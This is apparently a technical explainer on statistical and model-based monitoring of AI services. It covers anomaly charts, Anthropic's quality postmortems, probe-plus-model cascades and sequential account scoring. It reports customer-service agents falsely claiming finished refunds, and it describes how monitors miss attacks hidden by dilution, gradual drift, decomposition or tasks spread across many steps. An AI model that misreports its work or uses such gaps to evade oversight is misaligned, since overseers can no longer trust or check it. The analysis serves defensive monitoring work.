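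After *n* normal inputs, the latest one is as likely as any other to have the highest value along a given direction, so the chance is 1/*n*, and the same is true of the lowest value. Each direction therefore adds at most about 2/*n* to the chance of a false alarm, and *t* directions add at most about 2*t*/*n*. The researchers used 40 directions per layer, so a 32-layer model has 1,280, and this limit falls to 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The limit is a worst case, and the measured false-positive rate in the backdoor tests was below 1%. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of trigger uses in those tests.

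### Cumulative-sum charts

Some changes are too small to cross a daily threshold but last for weeks. A cumulative-sum chart, a method from industrial quality control, adds up the deviations from day to day:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

The sum starts at zero. Each day the company adds that day's score *z*ₜ and subtracts an allowance *k*. If the result is negative, the company resets the sum to zero. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance is usually half the shift the company wants to detect, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The limit *h* is often 4 or 5.

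Suppose a fault raises the score to 1.2 every day. The score stays well below a threshold of 3. With *k* = 0.5, the sum grows by 0.7 a day and passes a limit of 5 on the eighth day.

If daily scores are independent and normally distributed, the chart with those settings gives a false alarm about once in 930 days. It detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about 10 days on average, while a simple threshold of three standard deviations takes about 44 days and gives slightly more false alarms. The simple threshold is a little faster at detecting a sudden rise of three standard deviations, so a company may want both.

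The main drawback is delay. On a service with a million events a day and 5% variation, a rise of one standard deviation is 50,000 events a day, so about half a million extra events would occur before the alarm. The chart also accumulates errors in the baseline. If the company underestimates the growth of its service, every day's score will be slightly too high and the chart will eventually raise a false alarm. Updating the average every week prevents this, but a fault that lasts long enough then becomes part of the baseline, and an attacker could make an increase seem normal by making it gradual.

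### Masking and swamping

Anomalies in the baseline can make other anomalies harder to find, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose a service has these numbers of errors on ten days: 98, 101, 99, 102, 100, 97, 103, 100, 400 and 420. The last two days are abnormal, but they raise the mean to 162 and the standard deviation to about 131, so they are only 1.8 and 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If the baseline includes the day being tested, no value among ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

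Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor has a simple form of this weakness. After it flags an input, it widens the normal range to include that input, so a second input with the same values passes. This matters less if somebody investigates the first alarm, so the researchers reported how often the monitor caught a trigger the first time it appeared.

Swamping is the opposite error, in which anomalies distort the baseline so much that normal events look abnormal. If a fault causes about 400 errors a day throughout a four-week baseline, the return to the usual 100 after a repair will look like a serious deviation, and the company could waste time investigating it.

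Robust estimates reduce both problems. The median of the ten days above is 100.5, almost what it would be without the two bad days. In place of the standard deviation, the company can take each day's distance from the median, find the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.48. This multiplier makes the result comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. Here the result is about 3, so the two bad days have scores of roughly 100.

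The median has drawbacks too. If the data follow a normal distribution, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean for the same precision. It also fails once anomalies make up more than half of the history, as in the four-week example. And a robust baseline can flag every product launch as an anomaly, because it gives little weight to rare events.

The reverse problem occurs when software must learn to tell normal events from abnormal ones without labels, because rare anomalies have too little effect on what it learns. Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most, to a model with a backdoor. The method separated prompts containing the trigger from the others when there were 313 of them, but failed when there were only 10.

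### When weak signals are detectable at all

A company may score a million accounts, find no single score high enough to justify an alarm, and still want to know whether there are too many high scores overall. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), David Donoho and Jiashun Jin worked out when such an excess can be detected in normally distributed scores, and proposed a test for it called higher criticism.

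If nobody is misusing the service, the scores of all *n* accounts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0, 1). If a share *ε* of accounts is misusing it, those accounts have scores with a higher mean *μ*, and the scores as a whole follow the mixture (1 − *ε*)N(0, 1) + *ε*N(*μ*, 1). The theory describes how rare and how strong the signals are with two numbers, *β* and *r*:

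*ε* = *n*^(−*β*), with *β* between ½ and 1

*μ* = √(2*r* ln *n*), with *r* between 0 and 1

A larger *β* means that misuse is rarer, and a larger *r* means that it leaves a stronger trace. For each strength there is a limit to how rare misuse can be before it becomes undetectable. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) gives this detection boundary, which Yuri Ingster had derived before Jin did so independently:

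*β*\*(*r*) = ½ + *r*, if *r* is at most ¼

*β*\*(*r*) = 1 − (1 − √*r*)², if *r* is greater than ¼

As the number of accounts grows, a suitable test makes fewer errors if *β* is below the boundary, but every possible test gets closer to guessing if *β* is above it. The table below applies the theory to a million accounts. The figures are approximate because the results are exact only as *n* tends to infinity.

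| Accounts misusing the service | Mean score needed to detect that some exist | Resulting change in the sum of all scores | Mean score needed to identify most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 1.7 | 0.4 standard deviations | 4.1 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.01 | 5.0 |

The sum of the scores would reveal none of these groups. Higher criticism instead looks for too many small p-values. It sorts them from smallest, *p*₍₁₎, to largest, *p*₍ₙ₎, and calculates

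HC = max √*n* (*i*/*n* − *p*₍ᵢ₎) / √(*p*₍ᵢ₎(1 − *p*₍ᵢ₎))

where the maximum is usually over the smaller half of the p-values. At each position *i*, the formula compares the share of accounts with p-values at least that small with the share that chance would produce. Among a million normal accounts, about 1,000 should have p-values below 0.001, with a standard deviation of about 32. If 1,200 do, the excess is more than six standard deviations, even though no one account stands out. Higher criticism works everywhere below the boundary, and the company doesn't need to know *β* or *r*.

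A company can use the test to learn that misuse is probably happening without learning who is responsible. Identifying who is responsible requires much stronger evidence, as the last column shows. The company might get that evidence by adding up several observations of the same account.

The test also depends on an accurate baseline. If honest accounts produce 1,200 p-values below 0.001 because extreme scores are more common than the company assumed, higher criticism will raise an alarm every day. Heavier tails also move the detection boundary. If scores follow a Laplace distribution, 32 abnormal accounts among a million would need a mean about 4.9 standard deviations above normal to be detectable, instead of 2.6. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* shows that the test still reaches the best possible boundary for a family of distributions that includes this one.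 The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes later extensions, including cases where the abnormal scores are more or less spread out than the normal ones.

### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. On August 5, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a new version that could read much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26. One sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious syntax errors in code. The other sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

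On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Neither the corrupted characters nor the discarded words affected those services.

The share of requests misrouted is a poor guide to how many people were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had a much worse experience than others, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too.

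Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened its investigation in late August. As an invented example, suppose users mark 1% of normal answers as bad and 10% of answers from the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.07%. If the rate's standard deviation is normally 5% of its value, that rise is only 1.4 standard deviations. On these assumptions, a cumulative-sum chart would have raised an alarm after about six days.

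Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem either. The company normally used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups of users. It concluded that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Even an evaluation that routed its questions like customers' requests would have had difficulty detecting the problem at first. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly on the right server and 50% on the wrong one, sending 0.8% of questions to the wrong server lowers the average by 0.16 percentage points. It would take about 740,000 questions for that drop to equal three standard deviations, but only about 50 if all of them went to the affected servers.

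Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. The third bug was especially hard to isolate because it depended on how many requests the system processed together and whether debugging tools were running, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Splitting the traffic by model or region would not have produced a group in which every answer was wrong.

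Dilution explains only part of the delay. The problem was visible by August 29, when complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the rise to that day's change in traffic distribution. Listing recent changes next to the complaint figures might have helped more than a better statistical test.

Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and began testing for unexpected characters before releases. It replaced the approximate calculation behind the third bug with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems customers use and to build tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, lists it as resolved on September 17, six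 weeks after the first bug began.

### The Claude Code faults of 2026

A similar problem occurred the following spring, despite these changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a new series of complaints to three product changes, none of which affected customers who used the models directly through the company's API. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make answers faster. On March 26, it released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at coding.

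The first of these was a deliberate choice that applied to everyone who kept the default setting, so it was hardly hidden. The deletion bug was more like the routing error of 2025, because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated internal changes made it harder to reproduce, one of which suppressed it in most of the sessions engineers tried. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, when they were again hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It fixed the bug on April 10.

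The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it ran a broader set and removed lines from the instructions one at a time. If that means three percentage points on a test where the model normally gets 70%, the model would have to answer about 4,200 questions with the instruction and 4,200 without it for the difference to equal three standard deviations. Using the same questions for both versions could reduce that number.

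Anthropic reversed the instruction on April 20 and said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. Staff using a different version cannot encounter a fault that appears only in the public one. OpenAI had made the same change during its Codex investigation. Anthropic also said it would run broad evaluations of every change to the instructions for each model and gradually release changes that might make the model less capable.

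Both accounts come from the company responsible for the faults, and outsiders can't check most of the figures. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt Anthropic had denied the problem for weeks. Anthropic said it could find and fix the faults because users submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. One reproducible example can be better evidence than a small rise in a company-wide rate, because engineers can run it on each version and server to find where it fails.

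## Screening all traffic in stages

A company could have a capable language model read every request and response, but this is expensive. It can double the cost of a service if the monitor is about as capable as the model it watches, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). In staged screening, also called a cascade, a cheap monitor reads everything and passes a small share to an expensive, more accurate one, which reduces the cost.

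In the bank example, the agent opens a document with hidden instructions. The cheap monitor reads the document and the agent's tool calls and scores them. Its threshold can be low, because a false alarm at this stage leads only to another automatic check. If the score is below the threshold, the run continues without going to the expensive monitor. If the score is above it, the expensive monitor reads the same material, perhaps with more of the conversation, and clears the run, blocks it or alerts a reviewer.

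### Recall, false alarms and cost

Suppose the cheap monitor passes on a share *r*₁ of harmful requests and *f*₁ of legitimate ones. Of the requests it receives, the expensive monitor flags a share *r*₂ of the harmful ones and *f*₂ of the legitimate ones. For the whole system:

recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

false-positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

cost per request = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running the cheap and the expensive monitor on one request, and *p* is the share of all traffic that the cheap monitor passes to the expensive one. When harm is rare, *p* is almost equal to *f*₁.

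In the following example, the cheap monitor has a recall of 95% and passes 2% of legitimate traffic on to the expensive one. The expensive monitor has a recall of 90%, flags 0.5% of legitimate traffic and costs 100 times as much to run. The service receives 10 million requests a day, and the two monitors' errors are independent.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Relative cost |
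|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 95% | 2% | 200,000 | 1 |
| Expensive monitor alone | 90% | 0.5% | 50,000 | 100 |
| Both in stages | 85.5% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 3 |

Screening in stages has recall 4.5 percentage points lower than running the expensive monitor on everything, but it produces one-fiftieth as many false alarms at 3% of the cost. The 1,000 alerts would fit the review budget in the earlier examples. But if only 10 of the 10 million requests are harmful, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts will be correct.

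The saving depends on the price of the cheap monitor, because it runs on every request. If it costs a third as much per request as the expensive monitor and passes on 2% of requests, the staged system costs about 35% as much as running the expensive monitor on all traffic. Passing on 1% instead would only lower that to about 34%.

### When both monitors make the same mistakes

The formulas for recall and false positives are exact if *r*₂ and *f*₂ describe the requests that the cheap monitor passes on. If a company measures the expensive monitor on ordinary traffic instead, the figures are valid in these formulas only if the two monitors' errors are independent, which they often aren't. For example, both monitors may wrongly flag a security tester's request to exploit a weakness in a bank's network.

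The next table varies how many of the expensive monitor's false alarms fall among the 2% of requests it receives, while holding its false-positive rate on all legitimate traffic at 0.5%.

| Share of received legitimate requests that the expensive monitor flags | False-positive rate of the whole system | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent errors) | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
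| 25% (complete overlap) | 0.5% | 50,000 |

With complete overlap, the cheap monitor saves computation but does not remove a single one of the expensive monitor's false alarms.

Overlap improves recall, but by less than it increases false alarms. If the expensive monitor would also miss every harmful request that the cheap monitor misses, the system's recall is 90%. If the two monitors never miss the same request, it is 85%. A company that assumes the monitors' errors are independent will therefore get recall about right, but could underestimate its false alarms by a factor of 50.

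### Harm that the cheap monitor drops

The system's recall cannot exceed that of the first-stage monitor. In the example, a perfect second-stage monitor would raise recall from 85.5% to 95%, but the system would still miss the remaining 5% of harmful requests. Adding reviewers would not help either, because those requests never produce an alert.

The second-stage monitor's results don't show these losses either. It could catch 99% of the harmful requests it receives even if the first-stage monitor had already discarded half of all harmful requests. The company can discover this only through other checks, such as random audits of unflagged traffic or a separate monitor that reads the full log. OpenAI, for example, runs offline detection in addition to the classifiers that act during a conversation.

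Lowering the cheap monitor's threshold recovers some of the lost recall but raises cost and false alarms. Suppose the company sends 10% of legitimate traffic to the expensive monitor and the cheap monitor's recall rises to 99%. The system's recall then rises to 89%, its cost goes from 3 to 11, and false alarms increase from 1,000 to 5,000 a day if the monitors' errors are independent. False alarms could increase less in practice, because many of the additional requests will have only mildly suspicious scores and the expensive monitor may clear them easily.

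### Activation probes as the cheap monitor

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text, so no other model has to process the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe using every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

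The Anthropic researchers built monitors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's last-generation system checked prompts and responses separately. Its successor, the exchange classifier, was a single language model that read each response together with the prompt. The researchers then put a smaller language model in front of a newer exchange classifier, and they replaced that smaller model with a probe in the production system. The table uses their figures. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack method that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

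| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two language models in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The cost formula explains much of this. With two language models, the smaller one cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cost per request is then 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger model's cost, and the smaller model accounts for 77% of it, as Cunningham and colleagues also report. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5%, so the cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, the eightfold reduction in the table. Staging explains less of the earlier fall from 150 to 27.8. The newer exchange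 classifier already cost a third as much to run as the old one, and adding the smaller model in front of it reduced the cost by a further factor of only 1.8.

If the last-generation system added 23% to the cost of running a model, as the original version did, the production system would add about 0.8%. This agrees with Srikumar and Nguyen's figure of about 1%.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A shadow deployment normally scores real traffic without affecting what users see. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate must be about 0.05% or lower. On 10 million requests a day, that would be up to 5,000 wrongly blocked responses. The researchers compare the rate with 0.38% for the original system, but the last-generation system in their table refused only 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the two-stage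 system of language models, neither of which used a probe, refused less than the production system does, so the case for the probe is mainly that it uses less compute.

The evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found between one and two on average at the rate measured for the two language models in stages, so the difference could be due to chance.

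A probe that can stop a response midway has to score every token, and a single false alarm blocks the rest of the answer. The researchers reduced this risk by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one unusual word could not trigger it. The training labels covered whole conversations, so if a conversation began harmlessly and ended with weapons advice, ordinary training would teach the probe to flag the harmless beginning too. To avoid this, the researchers gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. This weighting largely ignores the harmless beginning, but heavily penalises a high score in a harmless conversation.

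Once the language model has been called in, the production system combines its score with the probe's, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the language model. On about 7,000 attempted attacks, the scores of the probe and a language model were less closely correlated than those of two language models, and combining the probe with a language model stopped more attacks than combining two language models. The researchers chose the weights on the same data that they used for this test, which would slightly overstate how well the combinations performed. They measured the correlation on attacks, so it does not show how much the false alarms overlap. The probe on its own also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

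### Two thresholds instead of one

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their cascade uses two thresholds to clear prompts with low probe scores, flag those with high scores immediately, and send only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. Flagging high scores immediately saves computation on obvious attacks and prevents the language model from wrongly clearing them. But no later stage catches the probe's errors at either extreme. If 0.05% of legitimate requests score above the upper threshold, a service with 10 million requests a day gets 5,000 false alarms a day from the probe alone.

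When the probe deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Another version made fewer errors than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. But the margins of error are wide, and they overlap for most of the cascades the researchers compared. Their measure of error also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a company with other priorities might prefer a different arrangement.

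These figures come from test sets, where the probe that the researchers chose for further work flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. At 10 million requests a day, that rate would produce 70,000 false alarms daily. The probe flagged 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 14% for Flash, and both missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. The probe missed 26% of conversations that became harmful over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

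### A short harmful request in a long prompt

Dilution can also happen within a single prompt. The long legitimate prompts in Google DeepMind's tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A 50-token request makes up about 1/18,000 of such a prompt, so it hardly affects an average score. A simple probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

One alternative, using the highest score anywhere in the prompt, found nearly all the attacks. But a long prompt contains many more words that might score high by accident, and one probe of this type flagged 82% of long legitimate prompts. The probe the researchers selected uses the highest average score across windows of ten tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long legitimate prompts. A company faces the same trade-off when it splits its traffic into small groups.

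A probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.3% of these attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train as one trained on short prompts.

### Screening by topic

The low-compute first stage can sort requests by topic instead of by danger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier monitor against biological weapons that covers all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines whether the content falls into a dangerous category and whether the user may see it. The monitor checks user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer, so it has several chances to catch the same harmful task.

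In a test representative of production traffic, the topic classifier had a recall of 96% and a precision of 74%. If 1% of traffic concerned biology, the classifier would pass about 1.3% of all traffic to the reasoning model, greatly reducing that model's work. The reasoning model alone would still have to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone trying to make a weapon, because the classifier isn't meant to do that.

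OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples, including some that an earlier version had missed, and it had a recall of 84% and a precision of 65%. Multiplying that recall by the topic classifier's 96% gives a poor estimate of the system's recall, about 80%, because typical harmful requests may be easier for the reasoning model and the classifier's figure covers all biological content, most of it harmless. The classifier's recall on weapons requests could be higher or lower. OpenAI acknowledges that it favoured recall and that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

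OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes this as another staged check: the system pauses the answer while a separate monitor decides whether to block it. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. The increase could reflect higher recall, more false alarms or both. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which makes each false alarm less disruptive.

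The topic of a request is less useful for screening agents that might misbehave on their own, since an agent can exceed its instructions during any kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for such behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. This rule takes no extra computing to apply and excludes conversations in which the model only writes text, but it leaves all agent traffic to be monitored, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power.

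### When the cheap monitor is more accurate

A monitor that uses more compute is not always better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested light detectors and language model judges on simulated customer-service agents that sometimes claimed to have issued a refund or changed a booking when the database showed otherwise. A light detector based on words and word pairs found 72% of these false claims by flagging 10% of runs, and took about a millisecond per run. The best language model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13% at the same flag rate and took about four seconds per run.

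The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task. Giving them the full task specification did not fix this. The detector, by contrast, had learned from labelled examples which wording tended to accompany false claims.

The gap between 72% and 13% is somewhat exaggerated. The published precision figures imply that about 45% of the runs in the judge's test contained false claims, compared with 7% in the detector's. At a rate of 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the runs with false claims. On data like the detector's, the judge would have found roughly 16%, still far less than 72%.

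It is less certain how well the detector would work elsewhere. The table gives the area under its ROC curve in several tests and its estimated recall at a 10% flag rate. The estimates assume normally distributed scores and a base rate of 7%.

| Test data | Area under the ROC curve | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the same tasks | 0.94 | 72% |
| Tasks absent from the training data | 0.83 | 45% |
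| Newer agents than in training | 0.73 | 31% |
| Airline tasks after training on retail, or the reverse | 0.69 | 26% |

The reported 72% matches the first row, so a company with new kinds of tasks should probably expect less. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, the area rose from 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83. A separate detector for coding agents, which used the sequence of tool calls instead of words, reached 0.95 on new tasks, while the best judge reached 0.54. Trained detectors therefore outperformed judges in two quite different settings, although each setting needed its own detector. Wording is also easy to change, and rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed about 20–25% of verdicts for both detectors and judges.

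For this fault, a language model judge reviewing the detector's alerts could discard many of the correct ones. A better second-stage check would look in the database to see whether the refund exists.

### Deciding which records to keep

Storing every trajectory is expensive, so a company may keep only some of them. It can decide whether to keep a trajectory before the run starts (head sampling) or after it ends (tail sampling).

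Suppose agents complete a million runs a day, of which 100 are harmful. If the company keeps a random 2%, chosen in advance, it stores 20,000 runs, of which two on average are harmful. If it instead waits until each run ends and keeps those that the cheap monitor in the earlier example would pass on, it stores about the same number, but 95 of them are harmful.

If the company chooses in advance which runs to keep, it loses 98 of the 100 harmful runs. But the remaining sample is representative, so the company can calculate a baseline from it, and it doesn't have to record the other runs. Choosing afterwards keeps far more of the harmful runs but loses the five that the monitor missed, which engineers would need to improve the monitor. The legitimate runs that remain are unusual, so their averages would be misleading.

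Choosing which runs to keep after they finish also requires temporary storage for every run in progress. If runs last an hour on average, there are about 42,000 in progress at any time. An agent that is always on may never finish a run, so the company has to decide at intervals what to keep. It might delete the record of an apparently harmless step before a later step reveals its purpose.

A company can combine the methods by keeping every flagged run and a random 1% of the rest. If it records each run's chance of being kept, it can give the randomly kept runs more weight and estimate totals correctly. It could also keep everything for 30 days before deleting most of it. That would preserve the evidence if someone discovered an intrusion two weeks later, but the company would need much more storage and would hold private data about many innocent users.

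## Combining weak signals across requests, accounts and time

A monitor that scores each request separately can miss misuse that only shows across several requests. Suppose a user asks an agent which machines on a network are running, then what software they use, and then whether a list of passwords works on them. A network administrator might ask for any of these, so each request gets a low score. But very few administrators do all of this to a dozen unrelated organisations in one week, so the requests are more suspicious together than separately.

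Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of misuse by its likelihood ratio. Suppose one kind of suspicious request makes up 1 in 11 requests from honest accounts and 2 in 11 from accounts used for misuse. Each suspicious request then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the odds of misuse start at one in a million, a single suspicious request raises them to two in a million, which is still too low to justify an investigation. Twenty such requests multiply the odds by about a million (2²⁰), making misuse about as likely as not.

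Ordinary requests are evidence too. They make up 10 in 11 requests from honest accounts and 9 in 11 from accounts engaged in misuse, so each has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. One ordinary request barely changes the odds of misuse, but 100 divide them by almost 38,000. An account that sends 20 suspicious requests and 100 ordinary ones therefore has odds of about 3 in 100,000, which is 28 times the starting odds but still far too low to justify action.

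### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test during the Second World War that adds up evidence of this kind until there is enough for a decision. It uses logarithms, so that the company can add likelihood ratios instead of multiplying them:

*S*ₙ = ln *L*₁ + ln *L*₂ + … + ln *L*ₙ

Here *L*₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first request, *L*₂ that of the second, and so on. The company chooses the share *a* of honest accounts it is willing to flag and the share *m* of misusing accounts it is willing to miss. It flags the account when the sum reaches ln((1 − *m*)/*a*), clears it when the sum falls to ln(*m*/(1 − *a*)), and otherwise waits for the next request.

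If the company accepts false alarms on 1 in 10,000 honest accounts and misses on 10% of misusing ones, the bounds are 9.1 and −2.3. A suspicious request adds 0.69 and an ordinary one subtracts 0.11, so 14 suspicious requests in a row are enough to flag an account and 22 ordinary ones to clear it. With the mixture of requests assumed above, the test needs about 200 requests on average to reach a decision on a misusing account. A test that used a fixed number of requests would need more than 300 for similar error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

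This test flags about 100 of every million honest accounts, so if the base rate of misuse is one account in a million, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts are guilty. The upper bound has to be about 13.8 for a flagged account to be as likely guilty as innocent.

### Harmless requests before and between suspicious ones

A company can't stop watching an account after 22 ordinary requests, because someone might steal the account's password the next day. It can instead keep the sum from falling below zero, as a cumulative-sum chart does. The table shows the highest value the sum reaches when 20 suspicious and 100 ordinary requests arrive in different orders.

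| Order of requests | Highest sum without a floor | Highest sum with a floor at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious requests first | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Ordinary requests first | 3.3 | 13.9 |
| Five ordinary requests after each suspicious one | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The floor stops a long harmless history from hiding a sudden change in behaviour, but ordinary requests that come between suspicious ones still lower the sum.

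If fewer than about 13% of an account's requests are suspicious, the sum tends to drift back to zero. This is reasonable for an account with one user, since 9% of an honest user's requests are suspicious. But a business customer may have 200 employees on one account, and if one of them misuses the model, the account's sum will hardly move. Detecting this would require a separate sum for each employee, project or target. As with splitting traffic into groups, more sums produce more false alarms.

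### When requests are not independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the requests are independent once we know whether the account is honest, and often they aren't. A student whose request fails may send it 20 times with small changes, and a program may send the same template all night. If the student's request has a likelihood ratio of 2 and every repetition counts as new evidence, the odds rise about a millionfold when they should only double. The company can reduce this error by removing near-duplicates or by counting each kind of request once a day.

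Honest users also differ from one another. Suppose that among a million accounts, one belongs to a criminal and 100 belong to security testers who send the same mixture of requests as the criminal. After 30 suspicious requests in a row, simple multiplication gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of misuse. The true odds cannot exceed 1 to 100, however many requests the account sends, because the testers' requests look the same as the criminal's.

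Dependence between requests can also make the evidence stronger than it would appear from multiplication alone. Three requests that each look routine may be much more suspicious if they concern the same machine and each uses the result of the previous one. Adding up separate scores ignores this order, so a monitor has to read the requests together to detect the sequence.

### Harmless steps within one trajectory

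Language models can read a whole conversation and judge its requests together. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen et al., 2025) tested monitors that reassess all of a user's requests so far each time a new one arrives. These monitors recognised decomposition attacks better than monitors that saw one request at a time. Mixing random harmless tasks into an attack made it harder to recognise.

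Pramod and colleagues made a similar comparison with nine language models. With every model, a monitor that read the whole conversation did better than one that read only the current message, and the area under its ROC curve was 0.033 to 0.089 higher. On Google's Gemma 4, a monitor that judged the agent's current action found 78% of decomposition attacks when it saw only the current message and 94% when it also saw everything before it. The attacks came from Chen and colleagues' dataset, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

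To test dilution, Pramod and colleagues made a second version of each of 582 attacks. In each gap between two harmful requests, they inserted a harmless one with 50% probability. A typical attack had seven requests, so it gained about three harmless ones, and the average transcript grew from 30 messages to 42. Recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points on Gemma 4 and 2 to 5 points on Qwen3.6. The share of attacks first flagged at a useful time changed by between −5 and +3 points on Gemma 4 and between −9 and +2 points on Qwen3.6.

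The monitors therefore performed well under light dilution. But the test mixed only three harmless requests with seven harmful ones, while an agent may take hundreds of ordinary steps. The researchers also lengthened only the harmful transcripts. A transcript counted as flagged if any message scored high enough, so the monitor had more chances to flag the longer ones, which may have offset part of the loss from dilution.

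Pramod and colleagues' timing results, 43% for the monitor that judged actions and 50% for the best monitor, come from thresholds chosen on the same data used to measure the results. When the researchers set the thresholds beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the figures fell to 21% and 38%. The researchers also examined 21 of the flags that came too early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message that the agent had not yet sent, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. A company that wants to stop an attack during preparation might count most of these early flags as successes.

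Giving a monitor more history is not always enough to catch a task spread over many steps. *Distributed Attacks in Persistent-State AI Control* (Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland, 2026), cited by Pramod and colleagues, studied an agent that spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were merely given more of the history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion was building up caught it.

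### Grouping alerts and conversations

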